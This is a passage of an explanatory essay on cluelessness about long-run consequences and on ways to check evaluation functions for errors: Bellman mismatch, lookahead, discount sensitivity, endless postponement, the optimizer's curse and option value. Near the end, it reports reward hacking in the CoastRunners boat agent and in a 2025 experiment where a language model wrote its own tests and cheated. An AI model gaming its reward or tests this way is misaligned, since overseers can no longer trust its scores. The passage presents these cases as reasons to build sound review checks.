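Indifference doesn't help here. The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different evidence from the arguments that it has too few, so finding both inconclusive is no reason to give each conclusion a probability of exactly one half. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases can't be maintained and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If we look hard enough at the woman crossing the road, we may indeed find weak reasons on both sides there too.

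Greaves points out that everyday choices have the same structure. A government deciding whether to raise taxes for schools has good arguments on each side and no agreed way to weigh them, and so does a person deciding whether to have children. Most people settle such questions somewhat arbitrarily without feeling paralysed. She takes this as a sign that the discomfort about charity either is excessive or comes from something else.

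### A range of probabilities

One way to represent complex cluelessness is to replace a single probability with a set of them, all of which the evidence allows. Suppose a donation for bednets does 10 units of foreseen good. In the long run it either adds another 100 or takes away 100, and p is the probability that it adds. Spending the same money to grant a sick child's wish does 1 unit of good and, for simplicity, has no long-run effects. The bednets have an expected value of

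10 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 90.

| p | Bednets | Wish | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −30 | 1 | wish |
| 0.4 | −10 | 1 | wish |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | bednets |
| 0.7 | 50 | 1 | bednets |

The ranking flips at p = 0.455. If the evidence allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7, it doesn't determine which donation is better.

The options aren't tied either. If they were, another 5 units of foreseen good would make the bednets the better option. But at p = 0.3 the bednets would then be worth only −25, so the ranking would still depend on p. The foreseen good would have to exceed 41 units for the bednets to be better at every p in the range.

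Mogensen combines such ranges with the *maximality rule*, under which an agent may prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every admissible probability. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on an average wish. By the 2018 estimates he cites from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the same money spent on bednets does as much good as preventing between two and ten deaths of young children. Even so, Mogensen concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good, impartially considered, need not prefer the bednets, because the indirect effects matter more and nobody can assess them. In his paper, published in 2021, he argues that no compelling decision theory yet gives the long run serious weight, reflects how uncertain we are, and still supports the usual rankings of charities, though he doesn't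 claim that the challenge is unanswerable.

The maximality rule can permit an option that is never the best choice, an awkward feature that Mogensen acknowledges. For example, if a third charity also does 10 units of foreseen good but has the opposite long-run effects, it is worth 110 − 200p. Whatever p is, either the bednets or the third charity is worth at least 10, so the wish is never the best choice. The rule still permits the wish because neither charity beats it throughout the range.

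An orthodox decision theorist would reject the range and require each person to settle on one value of p. Someone who settled on 0.5 would then give to bednets, someone at 0.4 would grant the wish, and neither would be clueless. Greaves allows that this view may be correct. Its drawback is that the choice between the charities depends on a number that the evidence doesn't favour over nearby values.

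### Is there a fact to be ignorant of?

Lenman's argument assumes that the total consequences of each option exist, although we can't know them. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts this. Suppose you help the woman across the road when you could have gone to the pub. To say that you chose the better act, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if you had gone to the pub.

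If the world involves chance, there is often no fact about what would have happened had someone acted differently. Hájek thinks it is false that a coin tossed in that other history would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails. Every conception in that history would also depend on chance, as would those in all later generations.

If the world involves no chance, "going to the pub" is too vague to determine what would follow. You might have arrived 17 milliseconds after a given second or 18, and the two arrivals might lead to entirely different descendants. Even if God told you that 17 would be better, you couldn't time your steps that finely. Hájek calls this *clumsiness* and thinks it is a worse problem than cluelessness. Some philosophers hold that there is one definite history for every act nobody performed, but Hájek finds this very hard to believe.

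One of his remedies is to compare acts by the chances of their outcomes. Suppose a psychopath considers wiring a doomsday device to a coin toss. There may be no fact about whether billions of people would die if he did, but the chance that they would is one half, which is enough to condemn the act.

The remedy suits an evaluation function because the value function for an uncertain process is already an average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Chess doesn't have this difficulty, since its rules fix every possible reply and so determine the value even of a move nobody played. For bednets, the remedy gives the evaluation function a definite quantity to estimate, but it doesn't provide the probabilities.

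### The chess comparison

Chess players also can't foresee most consequences of their moves. Moving a pawn one square instead of two can change every later move of the game, much as a few seconds' delay can change who is born. But players aren't clueless, because they can tell that someone with an extra queen will probably win without knowing how. They can also apply Shannon's formula without foreseeing the end of the game. Bostrom's comparison therefore answers the claim that we must trace an action's consequences in detail before we can evaluate it.

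But people learned that a queen is valuable by seeing many games finish. If Slater had seen only the first twenty moves of his master games, he could have counted every pawn and every legal move without learning how much any of them was worth, or even whether having more was good. We have no comparable record for humanity's long-run future. Extinction and technological maturity could serve as results, but nobody has yet observed a technological civilization reach either.

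*The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay on this debate, attributes a similar objection to the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni. The objection is that the evidence that people do well by acting on their best guesses comes from repeated bets, markets and other settings where they find out how they did, but nobody finds out how an action affected the whole future.

Better forecasting of near events only partly solves the problem. Records can show that peace made people richer over two centuries, but whether it improves the next million years may depend on processes that hardly operated in that period, such as the settlement of space. By contrast, anyone who doubts that Slater's formula holds for beginners can test it by collecting beginners' games.

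### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In a series of essays in 2025, DiGiovanni argued that even a range of probabilities understates our ignorance. To calculate an expected value, we need a complete list of possible outcomes. A chess programmer has one, because the rules define every legal position. We have no such list for the distant future, a problem DiGiovanni calls *unawareness*. We know only some of the possibilities, many of them only in outline, and the missing ones may determine whether an action does good or harm.

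We could add an entry to the list for "everything else", but we would have to give it a value. If we set it at zero for every option, we assume that the unknown possibilities cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that we have some evidence about them, and that it is mixed. People who try to improve the future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a promising plan look harmful, or the reverse. We also cannot assume that the possibilities we know are a fair sample of the rest, because our interests and experience affect which ones occur to us.

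He concludes that the expected values of most options cover wide, overlapping ranges, so impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to choose one over another. This doesn't make doing nothing the better choice, since inaction has unknown consequences too. People can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or care for those they love.

The argument depends on how wide the ranges are. If the unknown possibilities could shift the comparison between bednets and a wish by only 5 units either way, bednets would still rank higher, because their foreseen lead is 9. DiGiovanni gives reasons to expect a much larger shift, but nobody can measure it. The lack of feedback that undermines confident rankings also makes it hard to show that a particular ranking is hopeless.

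### Setting aside what we can't weigh

The researcher Jesse Clifton has proposed *bracketing*. Saving children's lives is a reason to give to bednets. If we can't say whether all the other effects are good or bad on balance, they give us no reason either way, so we should act on the reason we have. Clifton doesn't claim that the other effects cancel out. In the earlier example, bracketing sets aside the 100 units of uncertain good or harm and leaves the bednets ahead by 10 to 1.

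DiGiovanni objects that the result of bracketing depends on how we group the effects. Suppose an action saves lives now (+10), damages a political institution (−50), and has an effect on technology worth anywhere from −20 to +100. If we group the damage with the technology, the pair is worth between −70 and +50. We can't tell its sign, so we bracket it, and the remaining +10 favours the action. If we instead group the lives with the technology, the pair is worth between −10 and +110, so we bracket that, and the remaining −50 counts against the action. Bracketing therefore needs a reason to prefer one way of grouping effects, such as by when they occur or whom they affect. A rule that brackets everything after the next fifty years would produce definite advice, but it would bring back the fixed horizon that impartial consequentialists wanted to avoid.

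*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) defends simple rules of thumb for people who cannot foresee the distant consequences of their choices. The rules are meant to keep them from being unable to decide at all or spending too much effort on every decision. The paper distinguishes substantive rationality, which concerns the choice itself, from procedural rationality, which concerns how someone arrives at it. A person can follow a sensible procedure without knowing that the resulting choice is best.

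*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a forum post, asks why rules that work well on ordinary problems should also work for the distant future. The question is fair, since people trust counting pieces because of evidence from finished games, and no rule for the next million years has a comparable record. Even without such a record, a rule of thumb takes less work than a long calculation, which is an advantage if the calculation is no more reliable.

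### A simulation of clueless agents

*The Learning Trap*, an unreviewed entry in a July 2026 forum competition, tests some of these ideas with simulated agents. According to its authorship note, Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and its code, and the person who submitted it chose the line of argument, read the code and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent can work on one of ten projects at each step or do nothing, which is worth 0. The projects' true values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about half are harmful. After each step on a project, the agent sees a noisy measurement of its value. There are 300 runs of 500 steps each.

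| Agent | Average total value |
|---|---|
| holds precise probabilities and acts on them | about 661 |
| holds a range, and picks at random among options that nothing beats throughout it | about 670 |
| holds a range, and does nothing unless a project looks good throughout it | 0 |
| picks projects at random | near 0 |

An agent that knew the best project from the start would earn about 770 on average, so the first two do well. The cautious agent never acts, because its range for every project includes negative values at the start and it can't narrow a range without trying the project. This follows from its rule, so the 300 runs add no evidence for it. The random picker's success is more informative. It starts with eleven options it can't rank and has fewer than two left on average by step 100.

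Like Slater, and unlike the long-run forecaster, these agents have a measurement of what matters. The second simulation removes that measurement. The agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite unknown values and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on an arbitrary best guess earned an average of 0.001, the same as tossing a coin and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

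Its third model tries to escape the concession by comparing policies. Staying in a familiar field earns 1 per step. An unfamiliar field earns 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise does 50 units of harm once, after which the agent goes home. One visit reveals which it is. Over T steps, exploring gains T if the field is good and loses 51 if it is bad (the harm plus one step's lost earnings), so it is better on average when

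pT > 51(1 − p).

With 500 steps, p needs to be only about 0.09 for exploring to be better. If p could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.9 given the evidence, exploring is better at every value in that range, so it is preferred even under the maximality rule.

DiGiovanni makes three replies in a comment on the essay. First, he says he never recommended inaction. Second, discovering all the considerations that determine whether an action does good or harm, as a single visit does in the model, is much harder than discovering some new ones. Third, nobody knows T. If there were only ten steps, p would have to exceed 0.84 for exploring to be better, so an agent who can't rule out such a short future can't say that it is.

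The result depends just as much on the size of the harm. If a bad field did 5,000 units of damage instead of 50, p would have to exceed about 0.91 even with 500 steps, and staying at home would be the better choice throughout the range.

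## Checking an evaluation function when no final result arrives

A reviewer can't observe how an action affects the next million years, but can find some faults in a score much sooner. For example, a score can be inconsistent, or it can give the highest value to waiting forever for a payoff that nobody collects. A reviewer can run seven checks for such faults, starting with those that need only the score and some records.

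### Agreement with the next step

Temporal-difference learning corrects a state's score whenever it differs from the next payoff plus γ times the next state's score. A reviewer can measure this difference, called the *Bellman error*, without changing the scores.

When chance affects what happens next, the reviewer has to average over the possible next states. For example, the working machine has a one in four chance of being broken the next morning. Under the average criterion, the correct scores are 4 for a working machine and −16 for a broken one. Starting from a working machine, the day's payoff minus the average payoff, plus the next score, is 9 if the machine still works the next morning and −11 if it doesn't. Only the weighted average of these two numbers, ¾ × 9 − ¼ × 11 = 4, matches the working machine's score.

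*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the largest mismatch in any state is C, the largest error in the scores lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). If C is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the largest error could be anything from about 0.05 to 10.

The robot that earns 1 for every step it stays upright has a true value of 100. If the evaluation function scores it at 110, the error is 10, but the next step gives 1 + 0.99 × 110 = 109.9, a mismatch of only 0.1. The mismatch is small because the next score is also 10 too high.

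An error of 10 in every state wouldn't change any decision. But suppose plan A earns 1 per step forever and plan B earns 1.15, so their true values are 100 and 115. If the scores are 110 for A and 105 for B, both mismatches are 0.1 in size, and choosing the plan with the higher score means choosing the worse plan.

Small mismatches limit how much can be lost by following the score. If the reviewer calculates them using the action that looks best in each state, and none exceeds 0.1, the loss is at most 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 20. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves a tighter limit for stable processes, roughly those in which small deviations have limited later effects. If the score is already close to correct, that limit shrinks with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch quarters the limit.

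A large mismatch is more informative because it proves that some score is wrong. At γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 5 means that at least one score is off by at least 2.5. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) suggests finding the state with the largest mismatch and adding a term to the score to capture what the current terms miss there. The reviewer should also check the next state, since its score may be the wrong one.

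These limits hold only if the reviewer checks every state that could follow, but the records of a continuing process stop today. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no payoffs, so both states are worth 0. The records contain only the step from the first state to the second. At γ = 0.99, scores of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second agree perfectly, and so do scores of 9,900 and 10,000. An agency with thirty years of readings from a waste container has the same problem, because it can give the container's condition in year 30 any score and choose earlier scores to match.

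Fujimoto and colleagues also found the problem in standard simulated tasks. They trained scores by several methods on a million recorded steps. Directly minimizing the mismatch produced the smallest mismatch, but moving each score towards a temporarily fixed copy of the next score produced scores closer to the true values.

### Agreement with deeper lookahead

The reviewer can work out h steps instead of one, sum their discounted payoffs, and add the discounted score of the state reached. The same limits then apply with γʰ in place of γ, which narrows the range of possible errors. The table shows the result for the robot with a score of 110.

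| Steps of lookahead | New score | Change | Possible size of the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 10 |
| 69 | 105 | 5 | 3.3 to 10 |
| 230 | 101 | 9 | 8.2 to 10 |

Ten steps of lookahead would lower the score by less than 1, so a reviewer who stopped there might think the score was nearly right. Long lookahead is often too slow to use for every decision, but a reviewer can pick a few dozen states and run it on them for a week.

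The check relies on the model that predicts the consequences. If an engineer builds a reservoir's score from a model in which the reservoir never fills with silt, and the reviewer looks ahead with the same model, the score and the reviewer's prediction can agree no matter how far ahead the reviewer looks, and both can be wrong.

### Shortened versions and past decisions

A reviewer can also test a scoring method on a version of the problem that ends. She might assume the warehouse closes on day 30 with a known price for everything left, calculate the exact value of each state, and check whether the method produces similar scores. She can then repeat the test with the warehouse closing on day 60 and then on day 120.

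Success on short versions is evidence about the endless process only if the short versions come to resemble it. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* states such a condition for problems about when to stop and collect a payoff. The value of the shortened problem has to approach the value of the endless one as the imposed end moves further away.

A *backtest* applies the score to past decisions. The reviewer could score reservoir proposals from 1980 using only what people knew then, and compare the scores with what happened. But the records show results only for the reservoirs that governments built, and four decades don't cover all of a reservoir's effects. Moral choices about the very distant future have no such results to compare.

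The reviewer should settle on a formula before looking at the results. Suppose she has 20 past choices between two options, with known results for both, and tries 50 worthless formulas whose picks are independent coin flips. Any one formula has only a 2 percent chance of getting at least 15 right, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 65 percent.

### Finding where the choice flips

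A reviewer can report the discount factor γ at which the choice changes instead of defending a particular value. The wetland that prevents 50 euros of flood damage a year is worth 50/(1 − γ), which equals the factory's 1,000 euros when γ = 0.95. Without discounting, the damage prevented by the wetland adds up to 1,000 euros after 20 years.

| Flood damage prevented per year | Wetland is better if γ is above | Or, without discounting, after |
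|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 0.98 | 50 years |
| 50 euros | 0.95 | 20 years |
| 100 euros | 0.90 | 10 years |

If the damage is 50 euros a year, someone who favours a discount factor γ of 0.97 and someone who favours 0.999 can both support keeping the wetland. At 20 euros a year they disagree, so they would need to settle either the discount factor or the amount of damage.

The reviewer should try values throughout the range because the choice can change more than once, as it does in Grand-Clément and Petrik's three-action example.

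Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *EVAL*, observe that there is often no principled way to choose γ for a learning program. They trained a program to reach a goal on a small grid. A low γ could reduce the reward it earned, and where it spent its time changed clearly between γ = 0.87 (an effective horizon of about 8 steps) and γ = 0.93 (about 14 steps). They argue that the effective horizon should be longer than the time the process takes to settle into its long-run pattern. Their average-reward method can help estimate that time, so a reviewer can check γ against it.

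Varying the discount factor γ won't reveal a consequence that is missing from the model, such as the effect on the wetland's fish if the accounts omit them.

### Plans that never pay out

Suppose you can stop at any step t and collect t/(t + 1), or carry on and collect nothing yet. Without discounting, waiting one more step always pays slightly more, so no stopping time is best. But if you always wait, you get nothing. Discounting gives a definite answer:

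| Stop at step | Payoff | Discounted payoff at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.652 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.544 |

The best time to stop is step 4. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a simple way to find it, which is to stop as soon as stopping now is at least as good as stopping one step later. This rule is optimal here because once waiting another step isn't worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. The rule stops at the first step where (t + 1)² is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is step 31 when γ = 0.999.

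The earlier checks can miss this problem. Without discounting, a score of 1 for every state is consistent, because waiting gives a reward of 0 now and leads to another state with a score of 1. Testing shortened versions of the process doesn't reveal the problem either. If the process ends at step T, the best plan is to wait until T and receive a reward of T/(T + 1), which approaches 1 as T grows.

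The philosopher John Pollock posed a similar puzzle in 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). A bottle of wine keeps improving forever, so when should you drink it? *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a harsher case. A man in Purgatory can spend one day in Hell for two days in Heaven, which is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. At the end of each day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Each offer improves his prospects, so he always accepts and stays in Hell forever.

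*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes such cases in general terms. An endless series of choices, each of which seems sensible, leads towards an option worth far less than the values along the way suggest. In the stopping example, those values approach 1, but waiting forever is worth 0.

Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the man could avoid this fate if he could bind himself in advance to a fixed number of days. They don't blame a decision rule for disasters that happen only to people who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests rejecting that defence. The man would also have no best number of days to bind himself to, since one more day would always be better.

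Someone in this position has to accept a plan that is good enough. Pollock makes a related argument about planning in general in *Against Optimality*. There is usually no best plan, because a robot can almost always improve its plan by adding another useful errand. He therefore wants planners to look for improvements on the plans they already have.

The reviewer can detect endless postponement by simulating the recommended policy and comparing the score with the payoffs that arrive. If the score stays at 1 for a thousand steps while the payoffs stay at 0, the designer needs to add discounting, a deadline or a minimum gain from waiting. In the stopping example, requiring each further step to add at least 0.01 means stopping at step 9 with a payoff of 0.9. Without a similar rule, a charitable foundation whose investments grow faster than it discounts the future may postpone its grants forever.

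### Errors among the highest scores

Suppose two projects are each worth 10, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average. But if the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 12 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11. Someone who picks the project with the higher estimate will therefore overestimate its value by 1 on average.

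*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) includes a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's overestimate, which is zero on average.

The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options.

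The overestimate is smaller when some options really are better than others. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Shared errors also reduce the overestimate. If the two project estimates are always both high or both low, the higher one averages 10 and there is no disappointment.

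The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options, and to pull unreliable estimates further. Suppose the true values of projects average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Project A has an estimate of 15 with a typical error of 2, and project B has an estimate of 13 with a typical error of 1. Bayes' rule keeps one fifth of A's lead over the average and half of B's, which gives 11 for A and 11.5 for B, so B now ranks above A. If both estimates had the same typical error, the correction would lower them without changing their order.

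Ben-Haim asks where the planner should get the probabilities for this calculation. One answer is to estimate the spread of true values from the options themselves. Hierarchical Bayesian methods can do this, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used such an analysis. This approach works better for a hundred similar projects than for a unique decision.

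Adjusting the estimates doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

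Farquhar and colleagues measured a newer case in their 2025 experiment with a language model that wrote its own tests. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that weren't used in training. The researchers designed the task to make such cheating possible, so the result doesn't show how common cheating is.

A reviewer can keep a second measure away from the designers and compare it with the score as the search for high-scoring options continues. If the score keeps rising while the second measure levels off or falls, the search is probably finding errors in the evaluation function. People who haven't seen the scores should also inspect some of the highest-scoring options, because a random sample may contain none of the cases a search would find. Once designers start using the second measure to choose between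 options, it becomes part of the score, and the reviewer needs a new one.

### Steps that nobody can undo

If a score may be wrong, it should give extra credit to actions that people can reverse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing natural areas. They showed that losing future options counts against development even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

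Suppose draining a marsh today is worth 100. Leaving it alone has a 40 percent chance of being worth 200 and a 60 percent chance of being worth 20, and researchers will know which in ten years. The expected worth of leaving it alone is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92, so draining it looks better by 8.

But an owner who waits can still drain the marsh in ten years, which is worth 85 because the land comes into use later. She will keep the marsh if it turns out to be worth 200 and drain it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 85 = 131. The *option value* is 131 − 92 = 39, which she loses if she drains the marsh today.

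The option value comes entirely from what she expects to learn. If researchers will know no more in ten years than they do now, waiting is worth only 92. Delay can also reduce the value of draining so much that waiting is the worse choice. If draining later is worth only 30, waiting is worth 98, and she should drain the marsh now.

Uncertainty about the score, like uncertainty about the marsh, is a reason to prefer actions that people can undo. If a later review changes the weights, people can then revise what they did. But nobody will ever observe an action's total effect on the distant future, so any option value related to that effect has to come from other kinds of learning, such as better forecasts or better arguments about what matters.

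The number of remaining options is a poor measure of their value. Shannon's mobility term counts legal moves, but a hundred nearly identical options add little if nothing we could learn would make us switch between them. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a patient puts off an operation until she is too weak to have it. And a planner who always makes sacrifices to keep every option open never benefits from using any of them. Anyone who recommends waiting should say what they expect to learn and by when.

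### A reviewer's checklist

| Check | What to do | Warning sign | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Compare each score with the next payoff plus γ times the next score. Divide the largest mismatch by 1 − γ. | The result is larger than the gap between the options. | States missing from the records |
| Deeper lookahead | Recalculate a sample of scores many steps ahead. | The scores keep moving in one direction. | Errors in the model |
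| Known results | Test the method on shortened versions and past decisions, with the formula fixed in advance. | The best first action changes whenever the end moves. | Effects after the last record |
| Sensitivity | Report every discount factor and horizon at which the choice flips. | A flip lies within the range that people find reasonable. | Consequences nobody listed |
| Postponement | Simulate the policy and add up the payoffs it collects. | The score stays high and nothing arrives. | Payoffs due after the simulation stops |
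| High scores | Inspect the top options and compare them with a measure the designers haven't used. | The score rises and the other measure doesn't. | Faults that both measures share |
| Irreversible steps | List the options each action removes, what people may learn, and by when. | The action can't be undone and useful evidence is due soon. | Options nobody has thought of |
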